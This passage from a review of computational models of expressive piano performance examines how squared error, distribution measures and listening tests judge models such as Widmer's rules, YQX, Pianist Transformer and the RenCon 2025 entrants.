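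*PianoKontext* applies flow matching to classical piano music. It converts a score into audio with no expression, aligns this plain version with a recorded performance, and learns to generate the performance from the plain version. The performance can be longer or shorter than the plain version, which earlier flow-matching systems for editing audio did not allow.

*Peransformer* (2025) adds a discriminator, a second network that learns to distinguish generated performances from recorded ones. The main model then trains partly to produce performances that the discriminator classifies as recorded. The discriminator's training labels show where a performance came from, not how good it is, so a dull performance by a real pianist counts as a positive example.

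All these methods produce more realistic variety than plain squared error, but they still reward a model for resembling the recordings. How well it plays therefore depends on whose recordings people chose to include.

### Testing the distance against listeners

Researchers used to evaluate performance models by comparing curves by eye, running listening tests, or having an expert adjust the rules and listen again. Desain and Honing (1997), in *How to Evaluate Generative Models of Expression in Music Performance*, found it remarkable that nobody had fitted such models directly to real performances. They wanted to learn how much metre, phrasing, and local details of the score each contributed to the variation in a performance. Measuring a model's error against a recording suits that purpose, but using that error to decide which of two performances is more musical requires a further assumption.

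In *Sounding Out Reconstruction Error-Based Evaluation of Generative Models of Expressive Performance*, Peter, Cancino-Chacón and colleagues (2023) tested the usual way of comparing two models, in which both play the same piece and the one with the smaller error against a recorded pianist counts as better. Instead of two models, they compared two performances whose merits they already knew, one by another expert and one with randomised expression.

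They built the random performances to stay about as close to the experts as the experts were to one another. For tempo, they averaged the curves of all twenty-two pianists in the Vienna collection and sorted the moments of the excerpt into four equal groups, from fastest to slowest. They drew each moment's tempo at random from a bell curve centred on its group's mean. The result roughly follows the pianists' changes in tempo but jumps about from one note to the next. They did the same for loudness, articulation and timing.

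Peter and colleagues controlled the amount of noise through the width of the bell curve, which they set separately for each excerpt at two levels. Squared error identified the expert in half of the pairs at the lower level, which is no better than chance, and in 90 per cent at the higher level.

More than 250 people then took an online test with 16 pairs of short excerpts. Each pair contained one expert and one random performance, and participants tried to pick the expert. Over half of those who answered questions about their musical background had practised an instrument regularly for at least four years. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which each method picked the expert.

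| Randomised parameter | Squared error, less noise | Listeners, less noise | Squared error, more noise | Listeners, more noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tempo | 50 | 68 | 90 | 78 |
| Articulation | 50 | 62 | 90 | 75 |
| Timing | 50 | 59 | 90 | 55 |
| Loudness | 50 | 53 | 90 | 51 |

With tempo and articulation, listeners heard a difference that squared error missed completely. With loudness, they did no better than guessing even when squared error was right nine times out of ten. The timing result is less clear. Listeners' score of 59 per cent is higher than guessing would usually produce in 215 answers, but it fell when the noise increased, which would be odd if they were really hearing a difference. Peter and colleagues conclude that listeners largely failed on timing.

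The test has limits. Listeners could answer that they were undecided, which would lower the percentages if those answers were included in the totals. They were picking out the expert, which is slightly different from saying which performance they liked. The loudness result also does not show that loudness hardly matters. The random versions were still loudest in roughly the places where pianists are loudest, so listeners may have failed to notice only that the details were scrambled.

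Part of the trouble with squared error is that it ignores the order of the deviations. Suppose that a reference performance has six beats of exactly one second:

| Version | Beat lengths in seconds | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.05, 1.05, 1.05, 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.015 |
| B | 1.05, 0.95, 1.05, 0.95, 1.05, 0.95 | 0.015 |

Version A starts broadly and then moves on, as a pianist might shape a phrase. Version B limps. Their errors are identical.

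### When the random version wins

Peter and colleagues then repeated the comparison without listeners, on a much larger scale. They used 476 expert performances of 33 pieces or excerpts, about half of them by Chopin, and made 64 random versions of each piece. These versions were cruder than the earlier ones, because one value served as the centre for 90 per cent of the moments and only the top and bottom 5 per cent had centres of their own. The noise matched the typical disagreement among the pianists. Peter and colleagues assumed that a listener would almost always spot these versions, at least for tempo, but they didn't run a second listening test.

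Peter and colleagues used each expert performance in turn as the reference, and compared every other expert performance with every random version to see which had the smaller squared error. The random version had the smaller error in about 5 per cent of the loudness comparisons and 14 per cent of the tempo comparisons. They tried four ways of standardising the curves, and these figures come from the one that worked best.

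The averages combine very different results for different pieces. In 15 of the 33 pieces, the random versions had the higher squared error in more than 90 per cent of comparisons for both tempo and loudness. For one movement from a Beethoven sonata, the random version had the lower squared error in 88 per cent of the tempo comparisons but in none of the loudness comparisons.

This can happen because the mean is closer to the pianists than they are to one another. In the one-beat example, a pianist chosen at random differs from another by 0.08 on average, in squared error, while the mean differs from each of them by only 0.04. A version that stays near the mean therefore has a lower error than a real pianist, and it can still have a lower error after some random noise is added. In the Beethoven movement, the experts' tempo curves had a correlation of about 0.5 with one another and about 0.6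 with the random versions. The random versions also resembled each other closely, presumably because they all kept the few very slow moments that accounted for most of the variation.

The choice of reference also mattered. Peter and colleagues measured how consistently squared error gave the same winner when they changed the reference, on a scale where 1 means always. The average was 0.85 for loudness and 0.73 for tempo, but in 13 pieces the score was below 0.5 for at least one of the two. In those pieces, which of two models scored better could depend heavily on which pianist was in the collection.

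### Learning from distance alone

Training on squared error removes noise from a model's playing, because noise increases the expected error. It pushes the model towards the smooth average, which may sound quite good, so the model would not end up playing like these random performances. The experiments are therefore better evidence of how well squared error ranks performances than of how a perfectly trained model would play.

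Real models fall well short of perfect imitation, though, so it matters which errors remain. A training objective usually adds together the errors for several parameters, so a model can lower its total by matching fine details of loudness that listeners don't notice, while its tempo gets rougher in ways that they do. Researchers can give tempo more weight, but they would be relying on their own knowledge of listeners.

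Distance from human performances is a better guide to quality early in training than later. When a model plays far outside the human range, reducing its error will usually improve its playing. Within that range, a lower error no longer reliably means a better performance, and reducing it mainly moves the model's playing towards the middle. Training on more recordings would only make the estimate of that middle more precise.

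A model could still acquire something like judgment as a by-product, if representing what makes playing good were the easiest way to predict what pianists do. These experiments don't rule that out, but where good playing is unusual, a model that has learned only how pianists typically play may predict just as well.

### Replacing the measure

Measuring how far a model's output is from one recording is still a standard way to report results. *Gangqinpu* (2026) introduces a collection of 18,786 performances paired with scores and uses it to train a model that turns scores into performances. The paper reports absolute errors in velocity, note duration and the interval between note onsets, but warns that these measure "agreement with the reference performance rather than perceptual expressiveness".

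Peter and colleagues suggest testing on short excerpts, where errors are easier to locate, and choosing passages that pianists play in much the same way. They also suggest measuring how probable a performance is given many expert versions, instead of how far it lies from one. With enough recordings, this measure could classify both 0.9 and 1.3 seconds as normal and 1.1 as strange. They see promise in trained discriminators too, but point out that neither the probability measure nor the discriminators have any built-in connection to what listeners think.

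Other researchers compare performances using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a network computes to summarise a recording. An embedding can reflect the order of the notes and their context, so it could in principle distinguish the phrase from the limp in the six-beat example. Zhou and colleagues trained their model to place related scores and performances close together in a shared embedding space, then tested whether the embeddings were useful for assessing quality, ranking competition entrants and classifying mistakes. These tasks are more demanding than achieving low error, because people have already decided which entrant ranked higher and which notes were mistakes.

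In *Audio Foundation Models Outperform Symbolic Representations for Piano Performance Evaluation*, Dhiman (2026) used embeddings from networks pretrained on large amounts of audio to predict ratings of 19 perceptual dimensions of performance quality. The best version accounted for about 54 per cent of the variation in the ratings. It did better than a model that received only the key presses, even though Dhiman had synthesised the audio from those same key presses. The underlying information was the same, so the gain must have come from how the audio networks represented it. Such a measure is directly connected to listeners' judgments because it is trained on their ratings. A performance model trained with it would therefore no longer be learning from demonstrations alone. It is also uncertain how much of listeners' judgment the measure would capture, because Repp found that timing and loudness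 explained less than a fifth of the variation in judges' ratings of real recordings.

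## Playing pieces the model has never seen

A model can do well on the pieces in its training set by memorizing how pianists played them, so researchers test it on music they kept out of training. How much a good result proves depends on what they kept out, because music can be new to a model in several ways.

### Four kinds of novelty

The easiest test uses a new passage from a piece that is partly in the training set. Music repeats itself, and in a classical sonata movement much of the opening section usually returns near the end. A model trained on the first half can play a good deal of the second half by copying, so success shows only that it can match a passage to a similar one.

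A new piece by the same composer has unfamiliar themes but shares the composer's habits. Mozart often closed his phrases with stock formulas, and pianists have customary ways of playing them. If a model trained on some Mozart sonatas plays another one well, it has learned patterns that apply to Mozart generally.

A new style is harder, because habits that suit one repertoire can be wrong in another. Slowing down as much as many pianists do in Chopin would sound odd in most Bach. A model that plays both composers well has either learned principles that hold for both or learned to vary its playing with the music.

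If a piece is newly composed and nobody has recorded it, no recording of it can have got into the training data by accident. A new nocturne in imitation of Chopin is therefore a strict test of whether a model is remembering, but only a mild test of whether it can adapt, because the piece may sound very much like familiar music. This matters most for models trained on collections too large for anyone to check. The 2025 RenCon contest included a newly composed piece.

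### Rules learned from one pianist's Mozart

In 1999 the computer scientist Gerhard Widmer and his colleagues in Vienna began a project to find out how much of a pianist's playing a program could predict. One of their programs learned rules that a person can read. It was trained only on the melodies, 41,116 notes in all, from Roland Batik's recordings of 13 Mozart sonatas. Each note had 29 descriptors, such as its length, its place in the bar and the size of the leap to the next note. The program had to predict whether Batik lengthened or shortened each note, played it louder or softer, and detached it or joined it to the next.

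The program splits the notes into batches, learns rules from each batch, groups similar rules and replaces each group with a more general rule. It then keeps the most promising rules, in this case 17. If no rule applies to a note, the program makes no prediction. In *The Musical Expression Project*, Widmer had argued for learning programs that focus on what they can predict and show clearly when a case is outside what they can handle.

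Widmer's *On the Potential of AI and Machine Learning for Music Performance Analysis* gives three of the rules with their results on the training data. Coverage is the share of the pianist's lengthenings (or detached notes) that a rule predicts, and precision is the share of its predictions that are right.

| Rule | Right | Wrong | Coverage | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When two equal notes lead to a longer one, lengthen the second if it is metrically weak | 1,894 | 588 | 14.1% | 76% |
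| Lengthen a metrically weak note before an upward leap of more than a fourth, if the melody moved by at most a step to reach it | 259 | 132 | 1.9% | 66% |
| Leave a tiny gap after a metrically weak note before an upward leap of more than a fourth | 1,237 | 400 | 5.6% | 76% |

The counts for the first rule imply that Batik lengthened about 13,400 notes and did not lengthen about 20,600. As a baseline, predicting a lengthening every time would have been right for about 39 per cent of these notes, so 76 per cent is a real gain. But four rules together predicted only just under 23 per cent of his lengthenings.

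Widmer then applied the rules to Mozart played by another pianist, Philippe Entremont, and to Chopin played by 22 pianists. Coverage and precision barely fell, and some rules did better on Chopin than on the Mozart they were derived from. Widmer (2002), in *Machine Discoveries*, calls the rules' accuracy on new pianists and a new style surprisingly high.

The Chopin result is impressive for such simple rules, but it probably rests on little music. *Listen to 22 pianists playing Frédéric Chopin*, a page from Vienna's University of Music and Performing Arts (mdw), lists an early report on Widmer's project among the studies that used the Vienna recordings. If the rules were tested on those recordings, the Chopin consisted of 21 bars of an étude and 45 bars of a ballade. Recordings of 22 pianists playing the same 66 bars can show whether pianists agree, but they add no new musical situations.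 Precision also depends on how often pianists do what the rules predict. If they lengthen more notes in Chopin than in Mozart, a rule that predicts lengthening will be right more often in Chopin, even if it is no better at identifying which notes they lengthen.

Widmer noticed that the program's two rules about leaps resemble rules in the KTH model, whose makers had refined it using experts' verdicts. The program had learned only from demonstrations, so at least some of what experts approve of occurs often enough in good playing for a program to learn it.

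### Closer to a metronome

The 17 rules apply to single notes, but pianists also shape whole phrases. Widmer's group built a second learning program that fitted arch-shaped curves to the pianist's loudness and tempo in each phrase, at four levels from short groups of notes to long sections. For a phrase in a new piece, the program found the most similar phrase in its training data and copied its curves. They tested the program on sections of Mozart sonata movements and compared its error with the error of a mechanical performance, which keeps loudness and tempo constant.

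| | Squared error, mechanical | Squared error, learner | Correlation of learner with pianist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loudness | 0.0486 | 0.0360 | 0.62 |
| Tempo | 0.0282 | 0.0326 | 0.36 |

The learner's loudness was closer to the pianist's than constant loudness was, but its tempo was further away than a metronome's, even though it tended to speed up and slow down in the same places as the pianist. Simple arithmetic explains how both can be true. If a model's tempo varies as much as the pianist's, has the same average and has a correlation of r with it, the expected squared error is

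2(1 − r) × (variance of the pianist's tempo)

A metronome's error equals the variance of the pianist's tempo. A model that varies its tempo as widely as the pianist therefore has a larger error than the metronome whenever r is below 0.5. The model could reduce its error by varying its tempo less, and training on squared error pushes it towards the average for the same reason.

A system that combined the phrase arches with note-level rules won second prize at a RenCon contest in Tokyo in the early 2000s with the first movement of Mozart's sonata K. 280. The experiment had included two sections of that movement, and on the second, the phrase learner was further from the pianist than a mechanical performance in both loudness and tempo. The two systems differed slightly, and a second prize depends on who else entered. Still, anyone choosing models for unseen pieces by squared error alone might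 have rejected one that listeners liked.

### YQX at the 2008 contest

Widmer's student Sebastian Flossmann replaced fixed rules with probabilities. *Expressive Performance Rendering With Probabilistic Models* (Flossmann, 2012) describes YQX, which he trained on Magaloff's Chopin recordings. YQX is a probabilistic graphical model, meaning a network that specifies which quantities depend on which others and how probable their values are. It predicts a note's loudness, tempo and articulation from features of the score, including rhythm, melody, harmony, position in the phrase and Narmour's categories of melodic expectation.

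Some of these features are categories, such as whether the melody seems to come to rest, and others are measurements, such as the ratio of a note's length to the next one's. A standard way to combine the two in a network of this kind is a bell curve for each predicted value, centred on

a + b × (measured feature)

with a separate a and b for every category. Suppose that when a melody comes to rest, Magaloff slowed more before a long note than before a short one, but did nothing of the sort in the middle of a phrase. The network would then learn a large b for the first category and a b near zero for the second. To play a new note, the program works out its category and measurements and takes the most probable value.

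The basic version of YQX did this without using its earlier predictions, so the loudness it gave one note did not depend on the loudness it had given the note before. This version won RenCon in 2008, where the organisers set pieces that were new to the competing systems. Flossmann later added a method for using earlier predictions and split loudness and tempo into separate components, and the extended system won again in 2011. The 2011 entry also incorporated the Basis Mixer, which grew out of Grachten and Widmer's basis-function models.

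In 2008, YQX applied one pianist's habits to unfamiliar music well enough to beat its rivals, but it had no representation of how a performance was developing. A musician would need one to decide that a climax had come too early or that a second slowing was one too many. Winning also doesn't show that YQX played well, because its rivals may have been weak. Even after his system had won twice, Flossmann called the goal of a profoundly musical performance of an unknown piece "hardly ever reachable".

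He also observes that listeners spot a wrong-sounding moment at once but often cannot justify the reaction. YQX's training included no such reactions.

### Learning from ten billion tokens

Widmer's program and YQX each learned from a single pianist, and only from recordings with aligned scores. Such recordings are scarce, so *Pianist Transformer*, presented by a team from Nanjing University at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, trains a model in two stages, the first of which, pre-training, needs no alignment.

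The researchers represent each note by eight tokens, the units that the network reads and predicts. These give the pitch, the time since the previous note, the velocity, the duration and the state of the sustain pedal at four moments before the next note. Scores and performances use the same format, so the researchers could combine them in one collection of 10 billion tokens. Most of its sources hold performances that software transcribed from recordings. These include more than 10,000 classical works and over 1.1 million files of solo piano music, which the researchers filtered for quality. Another source supplied notated scores.

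During pre-training, the program hides 30 per cent of the tokens and the network learns to fill them in. If the hidden token is a velocity, the network has to estimate from the surrounding music how hard the pianist struck that note. The network is then fine-tuned to predict a pianist's performance from a score. The researchers used ASAP for this stage and held out a random tenth of the pieces for testing. When the finished model plays a piece, the program copies each pitch from the score and the model generates everything else.

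The team measured the results using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and rises as they overlap less. The table gives the average over velocity, duration, time between notes and pedalling.

| Performance | Divergence from human playing |
|---|---|
| Another human performance | 0.041 |
| Pianist Transformer | 0.163 |
| VirtuosoNet, graph-based version | 0.279 |
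| VirtuosoNet, earlier version | 0.284 |
| Pianist Transformer without pre-training | 0.410 |
| Literal score | 0.659 |

Pre-training made a large difference. The same network did worse without it than the older VirtuosoNet models, whose designers had supplied them with beats, bars and other musical structure. After pre-training, it did better than them without being given the positions of the bars.

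The measure is rather weak evidence of good playing, because the researchers pooled all the notes in the test pieces before comparing the distributions. A model could therefore score perfectly by using the right mix of loud and soft notes in the wrong places. Suppose a pianist plays the four notes at the end of a phrase with velocities of 62, 59, 51 and 48, and a model plays them with 48, 51, 59 and 62. The pianist gets quieter while the model gets louder, but the two sets of velocities are identical, so the divergence is 0.

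The team also counted only gaps of up to 200 milliseconds between notes and note durations of up to 500 milliseconds. They chose these ranges, which include over 90 per cent of the notes, because different models round long times differently. But a beat at a moderate tempo lasts more than half a second, so the restriction leaves out many of the long notes on which a pianist would linger.

### Has the model heard the piece before?

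Splitting ASAP by piece keeps the test pieces out of the fine-tuning data, but they may still appear in the pre-training data. The team acknowledges this possible overlap and calls for tests on newly composed music or on scores carefully checked against the training data.

Some overlap between the pre-training data and the test pieces seems very likely. One of the pieces in the team's listening test was a Chopin étude, and it would be surprising if more than a million piano transcriptions and 10,000 classical works included no recording of it. The overlap would matter because pre-training hides some of a pianist's velocities and timings and trains the network to restore them, which is close to the task in the test. It's therefore uncertain how many of the test pieces were unseen.

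To test whether the model was reproducing memorized performances, the researchers altered the test scores. They made five versions of each, transposed up or down by up to half an octave and set at 0.7 to 1.3 times the original speed. They altered the human performances in the same way and measured again. The divergence fell slightly, from 0.163 to 0.154.

This rules out the simplest kind of memorising, in which the model reproduces a stored sequence of keys and times, but the model could still have remembered the shape of a performance. A person who knows one recording of the étude by heart can hum it in another key, a little slower, with every hesitation in place. The divergence ignores which note gets which value, so it might also stay the same if the model's playing suited the music less well.

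To test a change of speed, the researchers stretched the human performance evenly, so a model does well if it plays the slow version as a slow-motion copy of the fast one. A pianist who took a piece 30 per cent slower might well rethink the phrasing and the balance between the hands. A model that changed these could score worse on this test.

The models' results across different periods are better evidence of adaptation. In the team's listening test, ratings of human-likeness for the older models dropped on Baroque and Classical music, sometimes below those for the literal score, which has no expressive variations. This is what one would expect if a model applies learned patterns to music they don't suit. Pianist Transformer's ratings held up across the periods. The researchers also mapped the network's internal representations and found that pre-training had arranged the music roughly in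 historical order, from Baroque to Impressionist, without any period labels.

The network therefore seems to have learned that different kinds of music should be played differently. However, the test included only one or two excerpts from each period and only one pop piece. On the pop piece, the model's advantage was mostly in how often it was ranked first, and one of the VirtuosoNet models came close to it in average ratings. The fine-tuning data contained no pop, but the pre-training data included piano parts from 909 popular songs.

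### The listening test

The researchers recruited 57 people and kept the answers of the 39 who passed attention checks and took a plausible amount of time. Eleven of the 39 had no formal musical training and six had more than ten years of it. The participants heard six excerpts of about 15 seconds, each in five versions: Pianist Transformer, two VirtuosoNet models, the literal score and a human pianist. They ranked the versions and rated them on several qualities without knowing which was which.

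Pianist Transformer received 32.7 per cent of first-place rankings, and the human performance received 30.8 per cent. The model also had the best average rank, 2.29, and ranked significantly better than the score played literally and both VirtuosoNet models. Listeners gave it higher average ratings than the human performance for rhythm, articulation and human-likeness, but not for loudness. The difference in rank between the model and the human performance was not statistically significant (p = 0.21), and the team concludes that the model reaches human-level quality.

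Thirty-nine listeners ranked performances of four excerpts, by Haydn, Beethoven, Chopin and Bach, giving 156 first-place votes in total. The percentages correspond to 51 votes for the model and 48 for the human, a lead of three votes for the model.

A p-value of 0.21 means that a difference this large could easily arise by chance if listeners liked the two equally, but it doesn't show that they did. If we treat the 156 votes as independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the model's lead in first places runs from about −11 to +14 percentage points, so the data are compatible with a clear preference for either the human or the model, or with no preference.

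To show equality, researchers would have to decide in advance how large a difference matters and then find that the whole interval lies within that limit. With a limit of five points either way, they would need around 1,000 votes, more than six times as many, and the two totals would have to be almost equal.

The listeners' ratings were also very noisy. As a check, the researchers played everyone the same clip of the Liszt excerpt twice, as though the two were different versions. The correlation between the two sets of ratings was 0.38 for rhythm, 0.35 for articulation, 0.16 for loudness and 0.13 for human-likeness, so a listener's first rating of human-likeness was almost no help in predicting their second.

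The team argues that this noise makes its findings more compelling, since listeners' preference for the model was strong enough to show despite it. That is right for the comparison with the VirtuosoNet models, where the difference was significant. But noise hides real differences, so the noisier the ratings, the less we can conclude from the failure to find a difference between the model and the human.

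All the excerpts were 15 seconds long and came from the openings of pieces. In that time a listener can tell whether a phrase sounds natural, but not whether the player has built towards a climax or given a returning theme a new character. Experienced musicians may hear more than most of these listeners did, but only six of the listeners had long training, which is too few to tell.

Even so, a fairly general audience listening to 15-second excerpts now puts a model trained on demonstrations first about as often as it does a skilled pianist. The older systems were well behind. In excerpts that short, these listeners couldn't easily hear whatever the model lacks.

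### From new pieces to judgment

Widmer's first rule shows that a model can succeed on new pieces with very little judgment. The rule is one sentence long, and nobody would call it musical judgment. It carried over to other pianists and to Chopin because pianists share the habit it describes and composers keep writing the pattern it applies to.

A large network contains many rules, and they depend on context. If it slows at phrase endings in Chopin, slows less in Bach and keeps moving where the harmony is unresolved, it is fair to ask whether a pianist's judgment is anything more than a larger set of such rules. This is the strongest argument that enough imitation amounts to judgment, and a test on new pieces cannot refute it. But a pianist can also judge other people's recordings, and a test of playing alone doesn't measure that ability.

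The evidence from new pieces is weak mainly because a model with only habits of style would usually succeed on them, as would a model with some judgment. Suppose a researcher thinks the two kinds of model equally likely, and expects the one with judgment to play an ordinary new Mozart movement acceptably nine times in ten and the one with only habits eight times in ten. A success then raises the probability of judgment from 50 per cent to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8), or about 53 per cent. If the usual habits go wrong in the piece, so that the model with only habits would succeed just two times in ten, the same success raises the probability to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.2), or about 82 per cent. The numbers are invented, but they show why the choice of piece matters more than the number of pieces.

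A natural place to look for such passages is the 588 notes that Widmer's first rule predicted Batik would lengthen but he did not. Sometimes he may have had a musical reason to move on, and sometimes either choice would have worked. We can't tell from his recordings which explanation applies to which note.

Widmer's framework isn't designed to distinguish harmless departures from mistakes either. In *The Musical Expression Project*, Widmer proposed evaluating models with methods that take account of musical aspects but avoid judgments of quality. That is reasonable for studying what pianists do, but it leaves out the information needed to make this distinction.

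Experts could listen to each of the 588 passages with and without the lengthening and mark the ones where the lengthening sounds wrong. A model that lengthened notes freely elsewhere but not in those passages would be tracking something closer to the experts' judgment than to Batik's average behaviour. For models trained on huge collections, a composer could write passages of this kind into a new piece, and the experts could record what would sound wrong in each before hearing any model play it.

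## How listeners rate the models

In a listening test, people hear several performances of the same music without knowing who or what produced them, and answer questions about each one. Their answers depend on the question, the music, their musical training and what they believe they are hearing, so two careful tests can give very different impressions of how close the models are to human pianists.

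### Quality, preference and identification

Researchers usually ask listeners to rate the quality of a performance, to choose between performances or rank them, or to identify whether a person or a machine was playing. Quality ratings often run from 1 to 5, and some people give higher marks than others. Choosing or ranking avoids that problem, but the winner may still be poor. Identification has a correct answer, but a machine can fool people without playing well.

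In *From Score to Sound*, Sudhoff, Velmurugan and colleagues (2026) asked all three questions about a robot arm that bows a cello. The robot calculates its bow strokes from the score of a beginner's piece and learned nothing from recordings of cellists. It plays on open strings, without fingering. For comparison, a cellist with ten years' experience played the same pieces in the same way. Most of the 132 participants were students, and most had some musical experience.

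The robot did best on a slow tune, *Long, Long Ago*. Non-musicians mostly took its clip for a person's, recognising it as a robot's only 8 times out of 29. But when they compared two unlabelled clips, about 70 per cent of non-musicians preferred the cellist's.

The researchers also told participants who was playing, but chose the label at random. On average, listeners rated the same recording 0.47 points higher out of 5 when they believed a human had made it. Tests hide the performer's identity for this reason, but this does not remove the effect entirely, because listeners guess, and those who guess "human" may give a higher rating.

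Just knowing that a human is taking part can change people's answers. Rodà, De Poli and Canazza Targon (2015), in *Toward a musical Turing test for automatic music performance*, told one group at a live concert that a human was among the performers and left another group to assume that computers had generated everything. The informed group used a narrower range of votes and was less confident.

### Passing for human

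*Algorithms can Mimic Human Piano Performance* (Canazza Targon, De Poli, Rodà and Schubert, 2017) provides the clearest evidence that sounding human differs from playing well. In the study, 172 people heard seven recordings of a piece by Friedrich Kuhlau. One was played by a pianist and six were generated by algorithms, including a deliberately mechanical version and a deliberately unmusical one. Participants rated how strongly they believed each performance was by a human and explained their answers.

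When listeners rated how human the performances seemed, the mechanical version had the lowest average. *Computational Models of Expressive Music Performance* reports that the highest rating went to a linear basis-function model, which is fairly simple. The human's rating was statistically indistinguishable from those of the remaining versions, including the deliberately unmusical one.

This can happen, according to the review, because a listener who hears very uneven timing may conclude that a child or a weak student is playing, since a computer could easily have kept perfect time. When Canazza Targon and colleagues sorted participants' explanations into themes, the most common was intuition, followed by expressiveness, imperfections, a general liking for the performance, and empathy. Some people thus judged a player to be human because of flaws and others because of quality, so a model could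 raise its score by playing better or by making more mistakes.

Classical piano experts and lay listeners gave similar ratings, but the experts were more confident in theirs. Expertise may still help people judge quality, which these ratings did not measure.

An identification test can also underrate a model. The review points out that one strange mistake can reveal that a computer is playing, however convincing the rest of the performance is. For a question about evaluative judgment, it is better to ask listeners how good the performance is and treat identification as a secondary result.

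### A contest for performance models

Individual researchers find it hard to run good listening tests. De Poli (2012) explains in *On Evaluating Systems for Generating Expressive Music Performance* that the RenCon contest began to deal with this problem. Its organisers held ten events between 2002 and 2013, mostly using music by Mozart and Chopin, and hoped that a computer would eventually beat humans in high-profile competitions. In *Rencon 2004*, Hiraga, Bresin and colleagues (2004) introduced a Turing test for musical expression and a reversed version called the Gnirut test. By 2008 the contest had separate categories for systems that worked alone and systems with human help.

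After the 2013 contest in Stockholm, RenCon stopped for twelve years. Researchers kept testing their own models but had no regular event for comparing them. Worrall, Yin and Collins describe this gap in *Comparative evaluation in the Wild* (2024) and introduce a model called Cue-Free Express + Pedal. In two listening studies, it outperformed the expressive playback available in professional music software. At the revived RenCon the following year, it came last in the online round. Both results can be right, because the model faced much stronger competition at RenCon.

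### The 2025 online round

Nine systems from six countries entered RenCon 2025. Each performed two pieces from a list of four, by Handel, Beethoven, Rachmaninoff and Amy Beach, and a third piece that its entrants chose. The organisers accepted entries as key presses or as finished audio. They played the key-press entries on a Disklavier, Yamaha's computer-controlled piano, and posted the recordings online without the systems' names.

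Twenty-four people answered the question "How would you rate [model]'s performance?" on a scale of 1 to 5. The single rating was meant to cover naturalness, expressivity, suitability and anything else that mattered to the listener. Half of the raters were researchers, a third were performers, and some were both.

The organisers gave more weight to raters who described themselves as more expert. This is reasonable if people can judge their own listening skill, but the Kuhlau test gives some reason to doubt that they can, since the musicians in it were more confident than the other listeners but didn't rate the performances differently.

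Director Musices, which uses the KTH performance rules from Stockholm, won with a score of 4.33, ahead of VirtuosoNet with 3.54. The win wasn't due to rules alone, because in this contest a rule about phrases shaped the system's timing, but a trained statistical model set its loudness.

### The live final

Eight of the nine systems went on to the final, held on 25 September 2025 at a music technology conference in Daejeon, South Korea. The composer Hayeon Bang wrote a new 94-bar piece for it, with a theme adapted from a Korean folk song and four variations in the styles of Bach, Mozart, Chopin and Rachmaninoff. The entrants received the score two days before the final.

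The pianist Hyeyoon Cho, who has a master's degree and a performer's diploma from Indiana University, provided the human performance. She practised the piece for seven hours over five days and recorded it on the hall's Disklavier on the day of the concert. The organisers then played her recording and the systems' entries in random order, without naming them. Cho did not play live, so the audience could not identify her performance by sight.

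Forty-eight audience members rated the performances. The table gives the results of both rounds. The descriptions mention transformers, the kind of neural network behind most language models.

| Performer | Main method | Online (24 raters) | Live (48 raters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human pianist | | | 4.40 |
| VirtuosoNet | recurrent networks with a style variable | 3.54 | 3.62 |
| Director Musices | phrase rule for timing, trained model for loudness | 4.33 | 3.06 |
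| Midihum | decision trees using over 400 score features | 3.32 | 2.90 |
| Contin-U | transformer that turns images of a score into audio | 3.00 | 2.90 |
| ScorePerLockNAR | transformer constrained by templates | 2.53 | 2.52 |
| RenConnoisseur | rules based on phrases and melodic contour | 2.53 | 2.40 |
| ElegantAIPianist | transformer with composer-specific styles | 3.19 | 2.08 |
| YQX+ | flow matching | 2.83 | 1.79 |
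| Cue-Free Express + Pedal | group of transformers | 2.31 | did not take part |

*RenCon 2025* does not give margins of error, but they can be roughly estimated. If individual ratings had a standard deviation of about one point, each live average would have a standard error of 1/√48, or about 0.14. A gap of less than about 0.4 between two performances could then easily be due to chance. The human's lead of 0.78 over VirtuosoNet and VirtuosoNet's lead of 0.56 over Director Musices are both well above that. Most of the gaps between neighbours further down the table are small enough to be due to chance.

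Thirty-six of the 48 raters, or 75 per cent, correctly identified the human. With nine performances to choose from, guessing would have been right about 11 per cent of the time, so this is a much stronger result than 75 per cent would be in a choice between two clips. However, the identifications and the ratings are not independent. Some raters may have picked the performance they liked best, and others may have raised a rating because they thought they had found the human. If believing a performance was human raised its rating by 0.47 points, as it did for the cello clips, that would explain a little over half of the rating gap between the pianist and VirtuosoNet.

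### What else affected the scores

The same velocity produces different loudness on different pianos, and most teams had no chance to try their entries on the piano in the hall. So before the concert, the organisers listened to the entries and adjusted the velocities by ear, for instance by raising the quiet notes of YQX+. They also added a light half-pedal to entries that had no pedalling, because listeners would otherwise have recognised those entries at once.

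These changes probably made the contest fairer, but they also mean that the audience partly rated the organisers' choices. Unlike the systems, Cho could hear how the piano responded as she played and adjust her touch. Some of her lead may reflect a better match to the piano rather than a better idea of the music. Adjusting to an unfamiliar instrument also takes judgment, but the contest gave the systems no opportunity to show that kind of judgment.

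During the concert, the organisers played the Director Musices entry twice because the first playback was too quiet. The second hearing may have helped the entry, or the false start may have hurt it. Its score fell by 1.27 points between the rounds, more than any other system's, but the music, the raters and the weighting of their votes had also changed, so nobody can say how much the playback problem contributed.

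The online round also let entrants choose some of their music, while the final gave everyone the same unfamiliar piece. Even so, VirtuosoNet, Director Musices and Midihum took the top three places in both rounds. This consistency across such different rounds makes the ranking more trustworthy than any individual score.

### Steady tempo and badly chosen variation

Midihum mainly changes how loud each note is and keeps the timing written in the score. It finished third of the eight systems in the final, tied with Contin-U to two decimal places. ScorePerLockNAR, which also kept nearly strict time, came fifth. The bottom three systems varied the tempo more and scored between 1.79 and 2.40.

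ScorePerLockNAR's lead over the next system is too small to rely on, but Midihum's lead over the bottom two is large enough. These listeners preferred a steady tempo to variation in the wrong places. A model can avoid misplaced variation by keeping the tempo steady, which takes no judgment, but then it can't shape phrases through timing. The two highest-rated performances, by Cho and VirtuosoNet, did vary the tempo.

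The organisers plotted tempo against loudness through the second variation. The plots for Cho's performance and VirtuosoNet's were smooth, connected curves, with similar loudness at similar speeds. Those for the lower-scoring systems were more broken up. This supports the idea that listeners respond to how changes in tempo and loudness fit together over a passage, which the total amount of variation does not show.

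The link between a wider spread of velocities and higher scores is based on at most eight performances, because the analysis left out Contin-U's audio. The organisers' adjustments could also have changed the spread that the audience heard.

### Rating timing and loudness separately

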